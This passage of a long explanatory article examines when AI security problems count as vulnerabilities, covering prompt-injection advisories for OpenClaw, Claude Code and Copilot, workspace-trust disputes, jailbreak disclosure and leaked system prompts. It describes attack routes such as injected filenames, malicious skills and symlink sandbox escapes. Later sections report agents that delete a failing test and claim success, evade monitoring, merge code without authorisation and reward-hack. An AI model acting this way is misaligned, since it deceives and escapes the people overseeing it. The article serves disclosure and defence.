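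OpenClaw's Trust page, which describes the project's wider security programme, could also mislead a researcher. It contains the sentence "Nothing is out of scope", and there the project offers to consider bounties for serious findings, whereas the policy rules out bounties.

### When prompt injection counts

OpenClaw's earlier policy excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without qualification. The later version excludes only "Prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)". Here, "auth" covers login and permission checks.

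Read literally, the old wording would have allowed the maintainers to dismiss a report of a web page that made the agent break out of its sandbox, just because the attack began with a prompt injection. Under the new wording, an injection neither qualifies nor disqualifies a report, and the researcher has to show which control failed.

Outcome C, the theft of a user's mail, would fail this test if the operator had allowed the agent to read mail and send messages, although Microsoft would probably rate the same theft Critical in its own email assistant. If the operator had set a rule against messaging outsiders and the agent got around that rule, OpenClaw's maintainers would treat this as a flaw to fix.

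The test therefore depends on which controls the operator has turned on. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's machine without a sandbox and without asking for approval, and its maintainers say the lack of approval prompts is intentional. With these settings, an injection has few controls to bypass, so very little that a hostile web page makes the agent do will count as a vulnerability. The same page might lead to a valid report if the operator uses the sandbox.

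This is consistent, because maintainers can't repair a control that nobody has switched on. But a short list of known vulnerabilities would therefore be poor evidence that the default settings are safe. OpenClaw's *Security* page calls the defaults "conservative", which is a fairer description of the limits on who can reach the agent. Most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, but pairing doesn't protect against malicious text on a web page that the agent reads for its operator.

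### Where 470 advisories clustered

Suwansathit and colleagues studied all 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 arrived in the second half of February, while developers were still fixing the first batch, and 247 followed in March and April.

The team sorted each advisory by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation took place, then mapped those parts to six stages of an attack, from gaining access to doing damage. Five stages come from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and the team added a sixth, "context manipulation", for attacks that mislead the model without running any code.

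| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Check logins and permissions | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Decide whose messages to accept | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | Confines the agent's commands | 39 | 8.3% |
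| Plugins and skills | Add other people's code and instructions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Connect to the operating system, the model's provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these flaws are of familiar kinds. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging services, and the code for each separately checked who was allowed to send messages. A recurring mistake was identifying people by details they could change on the messaging service. The command policy identified safe commands by their text, but the same command can be written in many ways, and attackers found versions that the policy misinterpreted. An attacker could also combine the flaws in three advisories, none rated above High, to get from a model's tool call to running code on the host machine.

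Only 11 advisories, or 2.3%, concerned the context window. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks use prompt injection. If a hostile web page misleads the model and the resulting command gets past the command policy, the advisory is counted under command policy. OpenClaw's rules also discourage reports of injection alone, so the people most likely to find such problems had little reason to report them. The study is better evidence of where developers can fix problems, which is mostly in ordinary code that checks identities and permissions.

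Those repairs can miss an attack by a malicious skill. A skill is a set of instructions that an operator installs, often from OpenClaw's online marketplace, and the agent treats it as trusted. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that carried out a two-stage attack through the model's context alone. The attack didn't pass through the command policy, so a tighter policy wouldn't have stopped it, though the marketplace can remove a bad skill. OpenClaw's maintainers apply a similar rule to plugins as to injection, and want evidence of a bypassed boundary, "not only malicious behavior from a trusted-installed plugin".

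### Injection as a precondition in Claude Code

In its advisories for Claude Code, Anthropic follows the same logic as OpenClaw's newer wording. It identifies a failed control as the vulnerability and mentions prompt injection only as something the attacker needs first.

*CVE-2025-55284*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Claude Code's confirmation prompts. Anthropic's list of safe commands, which the agent could run without asking, was too broad, so an attacker could get the agent to read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's consent. To do this reliably, the attacker needed "the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window". Anthropic fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.1, in version 1.0.4.

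A 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-39861, affected the sandbox that should have kept the agent's commands from writing outside the project folder. A sandboxed command could create a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, pointing outside the folder. When Claude Code, which runs outside the sandbox, later wrote to that path, it followed the link without asking the user. MITRE's *Sandbox Escape via Symlink Following Allows Arbitrary File Write Outside Workspace* (2026) explains that neither the sandboxed command nor Claude Code could have written there alone. A reliable attack again required prompt injection. The flaw scored 7.7, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64.

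The two records cite older kinds of weakness, such as command injection and mishandled links, instead of MITRE's catalogue entry for prompt injection. This classification helps engineers find flaws they can fix by shortening a list of commands or checking where a link leads.

*CVE-2025-66389* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a similar case in GitHub Copilot. One version could open files outside the project folder without the user's approval, which an attacker could exploit through indirect injection to steal data.

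All three cases count as vulnerabilities because a control failed. If a user had chosen to let Claude Code contact any server without asking, a planted instruction could have caused the same theft as CVE-2025-55284, but Anthropic would have had no broken confirmation prompt to fix.

### Workspace trust

A software project often includes settings that start other programs, for example to test the code. Coding tools therefore ask developers whether they trust a folder when they first open it. Microsoft calls this feature Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code, its code editor, and Claude Code has a similar dialog. Once the developer answers yes, the project's settings take effect.

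Anthropic treats a way to skip this dialog as a vulnerability. GitLab's advisory database records one case in which a project could include a settings file that put Claude Code in a permissive mode before the dialog appeared. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes another, in which a project could be made to look like a folder the developer had already trusted, so Claude Code ran the project's programs immediately.

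The two advisories appeared 37 days apart. Crosley argues in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* that they share a cause, because in both cases Claude Code read something from the project to decide whether to trust the project. Crosley proposes that the tool read nothing inside a folder until the user has approved that folder, and that it store the record of approved folders outside them.

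Anthropic has even issued an advisory about the wording of Claude Code's trust dialog. The dialog used to ask, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" It didn't explain that a yes would let the agent execute files there without asking again. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) reports that Anthropic rewrote the warning and that the advisory has a severity score of 8.8. Anthropic apparently didn't change what the agent could do after a yes.

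### Microsoft's answer to Tenable

The security company Tenable found that Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant inside Visual Studio Code, included the names of a project's files in the text it sent to the model. An attacker could publish a project with instructions in a file name. If a developer opened the project and asked Copilot anything, the assistant might follow those instructions and run a program that sent a file from the developer's computer to the attacker. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* notes that the attack didn't always work and that some steps needed the user's approval.

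Tenable submitted the finding to Microsoft in August 2025. Microsoft replied in October that the finding was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable responded that developers using an agent may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a set-up program is a normal step in many projects. It published the finding with a Medium severity rating and a note that Microsoft would not release a fix.

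Microsoft's verdict follows from its criteria. A developer who trusts a folder has agreed to let its authors' code run, so a hostile author gains little by also hiding instructions in a file name. Tenable also didn't show Copilot skipping a confirmation it should have requested. But the developer may have meant only to let the authors' tests run, without also letting them use file names to instruct an assistant, especially one that can reach files elsewhere on the computer. Visual Studio Code has since limited that access by requiring users to confirm any attempt to read or write a file outside the project folder, according to the technology news site The Stack.

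The dispute widened in May 2026. *TrustFall*, by the security company Adversa AI, describes how a malicious project could start its own program as soon as a developer accepted Claude Code's trust dialog. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, on the grounds that accepting the dialog is consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa found the same behaviour in command-line tools (CLIs) from Google, Cursor and GitHub. In all four tools, "yes" was the default answer, so a developer could accept by pressing Enter. Adversa's Serge Malenkovich told SecurityWeek that this was "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs".

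### Three CVEs that did not last

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. The company Phoenix Security searched it with AI tools, which found more than 100 possible flaws. The company narrowed these down to three, which it reported. All three involved text that Claude Code passed to the computer's command line without making it safe.

CVE-2026-35021 concerned Claude Code's function for opening files in an editor. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* argues that a malicious project could contain a file whose name includes a command. Claude Code put the name in quotation marks, but these don't stop the command line from running the command. Phoenix Security reported that the attack worked with both file names it tested.

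VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE, published it on 6 April with a severity score of 8.4 and marked it disputed a week later. It rejected the CVE on 29 May, according to the change history in *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026). VulnCheck's reason was that normal use of Claude Code cannot trigger the affected code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) includes this reason but still displays the 8.4, so a reader who looks only at the score could think the flaw is serious.

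Both sides may be right about the code. A line of code can be unsafe even if no attacker can get a file name to it, but then it is a weakness and not a vulnerability. Phoenix Security describes in more detail what happens when the editor function receives a bad file name than how a downloaded project would get one there. To overturn the rejection, a researcher would need to demonstrate the whole route from the project to the editor function in an unmodified copy of Claude Code.

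VulnCheck rejected the other two CVEs on the same day, for different reasons. Exploiting CVE-2026-35020 required control of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) records that VulnCheck considered this equivalent to already being able to run code. Phoenix Security disagreed and sent Anthropic eight scenarios in which an attacker could set the variables without running code, such as through a file in a project. If any of them works against the real product, the attacker gains a new ability, so this rejection depends on a factual question that further testing could settle.

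CVE-2026-35022 concerned commands in a project's settings that Claude Code runs to fetch login details. Companies can run Claude Code automatically, for example to review each proposed change to a project, and no trust dialog appears in this mode. Phoenix Security warned that an outsider could propose a change to the settings file and steal the company's passwords when the automatic review ran. Anthropic replied that the feature was "working as designed" and that whoever sets up the automation is responsible for deciding what to trust.

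VulnCheck came to the same conclusion, because Claude Code's help text warns people to use this mode only in trusted folders. Passwords could still be stolen, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) gives the verdict as "intended and described behavior rather than a vulnerability". Anthropic's 2025 advisory treated an unclear warning as a vulnerability with a score of 8.8, so the difference between the two verdicts comes from how clear the warning was.

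### Who should carry the risk?

Critics object that a trust dialog shifts a risk onto someone who can't judge it. The dialog appears when a developer first opens a project, often before the developer has read any of it. Many people would want an AI assistant's help to find out whether the project is safe, but they may not get it unless they first say they trust the project. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that refusing trust in Windsurf, another AI code editor, switches off its AI chat. Visual Studio Code also disables Copilot Chat in untrusted projects.

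The makers can reply that every program has to treat some party as trusted. Developers ran other people's build scripts long before they had AI agents, and no company can vouch for every project on the internet. If a maker accepted every report that began with a user trusting a hostile project, it would have to treat running a project's code, which developers need to do every day, as a vulnerability.

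The reply justifies asking users whether they trust a project. It also supports Microsoft and Anthropic's position that what results from a clear yes doesn't break a security boundary. But it doesn't justify making yes the default or putting people who answer no at such a disadvantage. A maker could give those people an assistant that reads and explains the project but can't run commands or contact other sites. A hostile file could still mislead that assistant about the project, but couldn't use it to steal anything. For people who answer yes, a sandbox that stays on would limit the damage if the project turned out to be hostile.

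In automated runs, an engineer decides once to trust a folder, and that decision also covers later changes by people the engineer doesn't know. A warning in the help text is weak protection, because the folder may be safe when the engineer reads the warning but contain a stranger's settings a week later. Phoenix Security suggested that Claude Code let engineers approve a specific version of the settings file in advance and refuse to run if the file has changed.

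## Are jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and unprovoked misbehaviour vulnerabilities?

Jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and unprovoked misbehaviour are usually not vulnerabilities by the criteria that most AI companies use. Most jailbreaks give users nothing that belongs to anyone else, most system prompts contain no secrets, and no attacker is involved when an agent deletes a file by mistake. There are exceptions, and a few are more dangerous than many flaws that companies fix as vulnerabilities.

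### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

In their review of Google's first year of AI bug bounties, Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session. Google's staff find it hard to tell whether two are duplicates. And any model may have an infinite number of them, so preventing them all "may be completely infeasible".

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session suits a chatbot that swears at someone who asked it to, but not one that helps with a weapon, because the user is then the attacker and the victims may never have used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Google complained that the harm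 from own-session effects is hard to assess. The harm from weapons advice is also hard to assess, because it depends on what the user does next and whether the answer contained anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, but it can still be large.

Google pays only the first person to report a problem, so it has to identify duplicates. Two reports of a conventional flaw are duplicates if the same repair fixes both, and engineers can usually check by finding the code at fault. Two jailbreaks with different wording may depend on the same gap in a model's training or on separate ones, and there is no code to inspect to find out which. Jailbreaks can also be too numerous for any bounty programme to treat each one as a separate finding. Gray Swan, which tests the safety of AI models, runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists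 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, all by 1,179 people.

However, this is a problem about whom to pay, and a programme can reduce it by counting jailbreak methods instead of individual successes. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) similarly argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that a report describing an easy way to get any email past a spam filter is valuable, while a report of one missed email is of little use because everyone expects some misses. In 2024 Google planned to fund research into jailbreaks, partly to find ways to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

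Google's claim that jailbreaks may be unlimited has held up well. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that safeguards had improved but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). But some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

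A model that holds out in one test can still be jailbroken. Five days after FAR.AI published those results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its chief executive, wrote that a universal jailbreak had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced help with cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

A possibly infinite supply of jailbreaks is a poor reason to turn reports away. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Windows, and Microsoft still fixes those it learns about. However, a repaired flaw in code usually stays repaired, whereas a model trained to refuse one wording may comply with another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a company can make progress by accepting reports, even if it never finishes. Because the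 supply may be infinite, the company still has good reason to call refusal training a mitigation and to promise nothing more.

### CERT/CC's notes

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has published jailbreaks in the same format it uses for software flaws. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) describes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards as a "jailbreak vulnerability".

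Three months later, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One of the two methods worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and the other worked on seven of the eight. Almost exactly the same wording got past the safeguards of different companies' models, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought their reach across so many products increased the risk.

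DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by one of the methods, although the same note lists DeepSeek's model among those on which the method worked. Six other companies had not sent a statement when CERT/CC last revised the note.

The note is better evidence that some jailbreaks need to be handled like vulnerabilities than that they are vulnerabilities. When one method works on eight products, someone has to tell all the makers and give them time to respond before publishing it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, makes this argument about universal jailbreaks, which it calls "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A company's own bounty is poorly suited to this coordination because it covers only that company's products.

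The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also borrowed from how vulnerabilities are handled, without insisting that "safeguard bypasses" be called vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they support bounty programmes for these bypasses, by analogy with the way vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software safer. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date, and that it's unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

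### When a safeguard protects outsiders

The safeguards on the most capable 2026 models, unlike a filter against swearing, are meant to protect people other than the user. A safeguard against help with bioweapons or cyberattacks protects people who never agreed to the product's terms and can't switch to a safer product.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on such a safeguard. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to turn both off for every customer. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials apparently knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the jailbreak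 let people use the model to search software for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and thought the response was disproportionate. The jailbreak exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also suspected that no current model could resist every jailbreak.

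Anthropic and the government seem to have applied different parts of the usual test. Anthropic looked at the demonstrated harm, which was slight, while the government apparently looked at the safeguard, which had failed. If a safeguard is what makes a model acceptable to release, any way around it is alarming, even if the first person to find one does nothing harmful. But officials who took that view consistently would have to suspend every model, because testers keep finding ways around the safeguards on all of them.

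Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic also opened a channel for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are. These arrangements closely resemble how companies handle vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's bounty policy from the month before the suspension excludes jailbreaks.

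Some jailbreaks also look like failures of authorisation. Suppose a company offers the public a model with biology safeguards and gives vetted laboratories a version without them. A stranger who jailbreaks the public version gets something the company reserves for people it has approved. OpenAI's rule that access beyond a user's permissions belongs in its security programme would seem to cover this. But unlike an ordinary access control, the restriction is enforced only by the model's training or a fallible classifier. A company that needs a firm boundary would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the public model altogether.

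Not every bypass of such a safeguard deserves an urgent response. In its list of content issues, Microsoft applies a useful test of whether weapons information is already public and whether content for other malicious uses significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm. A bypass that got a model to repeat an encyclopaedia article on nerve agents would fail this test, even if the method was clever.

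### "Flaws" as a separate category

Cattell and Ghosh want to keep the existing definition of a vulnerability and add a second category, the flaw. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour that falls outside the stated intent and scope of a model's design, including biased decisions and other failures that harm people without involving security. Under their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, researchers would report flaws through a process modelled on the one for vulnerabilities, which gives the maker notice and time to respond before the public learns of the problem.

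They argue that the existing process can't handle these reports without changes, because people expect models to make mistakes. They distinguish one-off errors, which fall within a model's normal error rate, from systematic errors, which come from an unintended statistical bias and make the model fail at some category of task. A loan model that wrongly rejects one applicant has made a one-off error. If it rejects people from one district far more often than similar people elsewhere, the error is systematic, and a researcher needs many cases to show it. A few errors are so serious that a single case is enough.

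These reports are hard to assess. Cattell and Ghosh warn that a researcher can collect damning examples from a system that works as well as anyone could expect. A developer can also reject a valid report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and Ghosh propose an adjudication process that would decide which flaws are valid by judging them against the model card, a document in which the developer describes what the model is for.

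The weakness is that developers write their own model cards, so a company that promises little can dismiss almost any report as outside the model's scope. In security, makers also choose which boundaries to promise, but the CVE definition counts implicit policies too. Cattell and Ghosh quoted the older, harm-only version of that definition. The newer wording can cover more AI reports, but another category is still needed because the definition requires a *security* policy, and a company's promise to treat loan applicants fairly isn't one.

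In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early step that depends on AI companies choosing to take part. They want an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks on one scale, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies and so has an interest in this work, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper also have direct experience of how the companies respond to reports.

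### Leaked system prompts

Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that a model can repeat anything in its context window, including the system prompt. Telling the model to keep the prompt private makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, so developers should assume that users will eventually read their system prompts.

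Security engineers have long avoided relying on the secrecy of a design. Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of its design. A system prompt is part of a product's design, so by their advice the product's security should not depend on keeping the prompt secret.

It can also be hard to tell whether a leak happened. The jailbreak report that DeepSeek received in March 2025 included what looked like the model's system prompt and internal parameters, but DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. Only the maker can confirm a leak, but a researcher can gather some evidence by asking for the prompt in several new conversations, because a model is more likely to repeat a real prompt word for word than an invented one.

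The case against Microsoft's position is that a leaked prompt helps an attacker plan, since it may list the assistant's tools and its instructions for handling suspicious requests. Some makers do record leaks as vulnerabilities. For example, the maker of one monitoring product recorded a flaw, with a severity score of 4.3, in which the assistant disclosed its system prompt to a logged-in user. But an attacker who has the prompt still has to get the assistant to do something harmful, and the maker can judge the attack by that result.

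What matters most is what the prompt contains.

| Contents of the leaked prompt | Is there a vulnerability? | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on tone, topics and format | No | Nothing, or treat the leak as a business matter |
| Descriptions of the assistant's tools | Not by itself | Check that each tool is safe if an attacker knows about it |
| A working password or key | Yes, because users can read a credential that isn't theirs | Replace the credential and store it where the model can't read it |
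| An access rule that no code enforces | Yes, but the missing check is the flaw, not the leak | Enforce the rule in ordinary code |
| Confidential facts, such as unreleased prices | Arguably, because users can read data the developer meant to protect | Remove the facts until they are public |

The access rule is the easiest of these to misjudge. Suppose a company's personnel assistant can look up every employee's salary, and a rule in its system prompt allows it to discuss salaries only with managers. An employee who extracts the prompt learns this rule and may also realise that nothing else protects the salaries. The employee can then try to get them by claiming to be a manager. This vulnerability existed before the leak, and rewording the prompt to resist extraction wouldn't fix it. The developer has to make the salary database check who is logged in. Anyone could then read the rule without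 gaining access to a salary. A researcher should therefore report the missing check and demonstrate it by retrieving a made-up salary record, instead of submitting a copy of the prompt.

In any of these cases, a developer can ask whether the product would still be safe if the company published its system prompt. If not, the prompt contains something that should be kept elsewhere. Microsoft's blanket rule works for companies that already keep credentials and access rules out of their prompts. It could mislead a researcher who has found a working password in a prompt into thinking Microsoft wouldn't want to know about it.

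### Does "can be exploited" require an attacker?

Agents also do damage when nobody has attacked them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in a similar share. Some agents merged code into the main version of a project without authorisation. Others falsely claimed that a second agent had reviewed and approved their work.

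In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a project's tests. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, then gave the developer a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

Under the first half of the CVE definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone *can* exploit to do harm. Nobody has to have exploited it yet, and companies routinely assign CVEs to flaws that researchers found before any attacker did. But the wording implies that someone could cause the harm on purpose, and nothing in the session suggests that an outsider could have made the agent delete the test. The deletion looks rather dishonest, but it was a bug, because the developer's own request led to the loss of one of the developer's own tests.

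Someone assessing a report of unprovoked damage should ask whether another person could provoke it. Suppose an agent looks after a shared disk and deletes other people's files whenever space runs low. If the disk fills up by chance, the agent is unreliable. But a user who has no right to delete those files could fill the disk deliberately so that the agent deletes them. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second it is a confused deputy, and the report describes a vulnerability.

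The second half of the definition, which concerns violated security policies, doesn't mention exploitation, so it arguably covers an agent that merges code without authorisation, even if no attacker is involved. But it would then also cover an employee who merges code without the required review. Most engineers would blame the employee, unless the company had set up its code-hosting service to require a review and the service had allowed the merge anyway. Likewise, when an agent merges unreviewed code, the service has a vulnerability if it should have refused the merge, but the agent has merely disobeyed an instruction if the review rule existed only as an instruction to it.

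### Bad judgment or too much permission?

When an agent misuses a permission it needs, that is a reliability failure. Giving an agent permissions its task doesn't require is a design weakness, even if the model's own mistake triggers the damage, because a stranger's email could have triggered it just as easily.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan that shows how an assessor might tell a vulnerability from other misbehaviour. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers' tools keep files for reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If a real company wanted an agent to clear only one team's files, it should not have let the agent delete another team's. An attacker could abuse that permission too, and the company can remove it. If the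 company wanted the agent to manage the whole cache, the agent needed the permission, and its mistake was not checking whether anyone was using the file. No security boundary failed in that case, though the company could limit the damage by keeping deleted files for a week.

The agent that deleted the failing test is a clearer case of unreliability. A coding agent needs to be able to change and delete tests, so its permissions were not excessive. The usual protection is for a person to review the changes, but the agent's summary made that review less effective, because a reviewer who read only the summary would have approved the work. Companies that rely on human approval to contain their agents should show reviewers the changes themselves, not just the agent's description of them.

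Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes agents that got out of an isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Such cases are different because a boundary that should have contained the agent failed, whether or not an attacker was involved.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan published rates of cheating, or "reward hacking", for 20 models. It tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

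These figures measure reliability, not vulnerabilities. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Only the last could be a security failure, and only if more than an instruction enforced the boundary. Gray Swan also wrote the scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's result doesn't mean it cheats on most jobs in ordinary use.

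The rates still help anyone deciding what to let an agent do. On tasks like Gray Swan's, even the best model would cheat about eight times in a thousand. An operator who gives it control of something valuable therefore needs limits that work when it cheats, as well as when a stranger's text misleads it. Gray Swan sees cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's own capability tests, and warns that a model which pursues a goal by unauthorised means may cause harm once people rely on it.

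Evidence on how much harm this already causes is weak. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints about agents from public posts. Of its 3,607 reports, 622 describe destructive actions and 121 involve irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than about a session where nothing went wrong. Users complain of such damage fairly often, but the collection can't establish how often agents cause it.

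### Serious problems without the label

The largest AI companies agree that a problem can be serious without being a vulnerability. When Brown and Jaycox explained why Google excluded jailbreaks, they acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic accept some reports of safety problems that they don't class as vulnerabilities. Cattell and Ghosh agree with the distinction, but want a formal process for these problems to match the one for vulnerabilities.

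Critics of the companies' approach accept that the categories differ but object to the consequences. A researcher who reports a vulnerability can usually expect an acknowledgement, some legal protection and eventual permission to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who report jailbreaks often get none of these. Testing a model for harmful answers can breach the maker's terms of use, and promises not to sue researchers may not apply to work that the bug bounty excludes. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they found no acknowledgement, no way to track a report, and nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

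Google reportedly holds that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. That may be true of fixing jailbreaks, but a company still has to learn about the most dangerous ones quickly. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The email went to the address listed in the company's bounty rules for reports about model behaviour, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

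## When does a finding get a CVE, and what follows if it does not?

A finding gets a CVE when an organisation authorised by the CVE Program judges it to be a vulnerability and someone has published it or is about to. For most well-known products, that organisation is the maker. If a finding has no CVE, the maker can still fix it and pay a reward, but security scanners are likely to miss it and customers may never hear of it.

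### Who assigns the numbers

The authorised organisations, called CNAs, include software makers, open-source projects, research companies and bug bounty platforms. Their number grew from 23 in 2016 to 502 by the end of March 2026 (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026), and to more than 530 by August (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Each has an approved scope, which for a software maker is usually its own products. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and a few CNAs of last resort cover products that no other CNA covers.

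The CNA with the most suitable scope has a "right of first refusal". Suppose the company behind the email assistant is a CNA, and a researcher has demonstrated outcome C, in which a stranger's message makes the assistant send out private mail. If the researcher has already published the finding, the company can refuse to assign a CVE, but a Root must then decide whether there is a vulnerability. The company is also treated as refusing if it doesn't respond within 72 hours or has a published policy of not assigning CVEs for such findings. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

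If the finding is still secret, the next step depends on the company's reason for not assigning a CVE. If the company denies that outcome C is a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a formal dispute. If it agrees that outcome C is a vulnerability but prefers not to assign a number, the researcher can go straight to a CNA of last resort, a route the CVE Program made explicit in August 2026.

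Some makers use a "bug bar", giving CVEs only to flaws above a set level of risk. MITRE, which runs one of the CNAs of last resort, says disputes over validity with these makers commonly end with an order to assign a CVE. MITRE doesn't name any companies, but Microsoft uses the term "bug bar" for its own severity classification. When a researcher wins such a dispute, MITRE puts the request in the same queue as all the others.

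### How a dispute runs

A supplier can also dispute a CVE that someone else has published about its product. The CVE Program (2022) set out the procedure in a policy it later revised (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2025). Under the 2022 version, the objecting party first sends its reasons to the CNA responsible for the product. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and normally another five to decide it. A party that still disagrees can appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root. The Council of Roots may then take up the case, and its decision is final.

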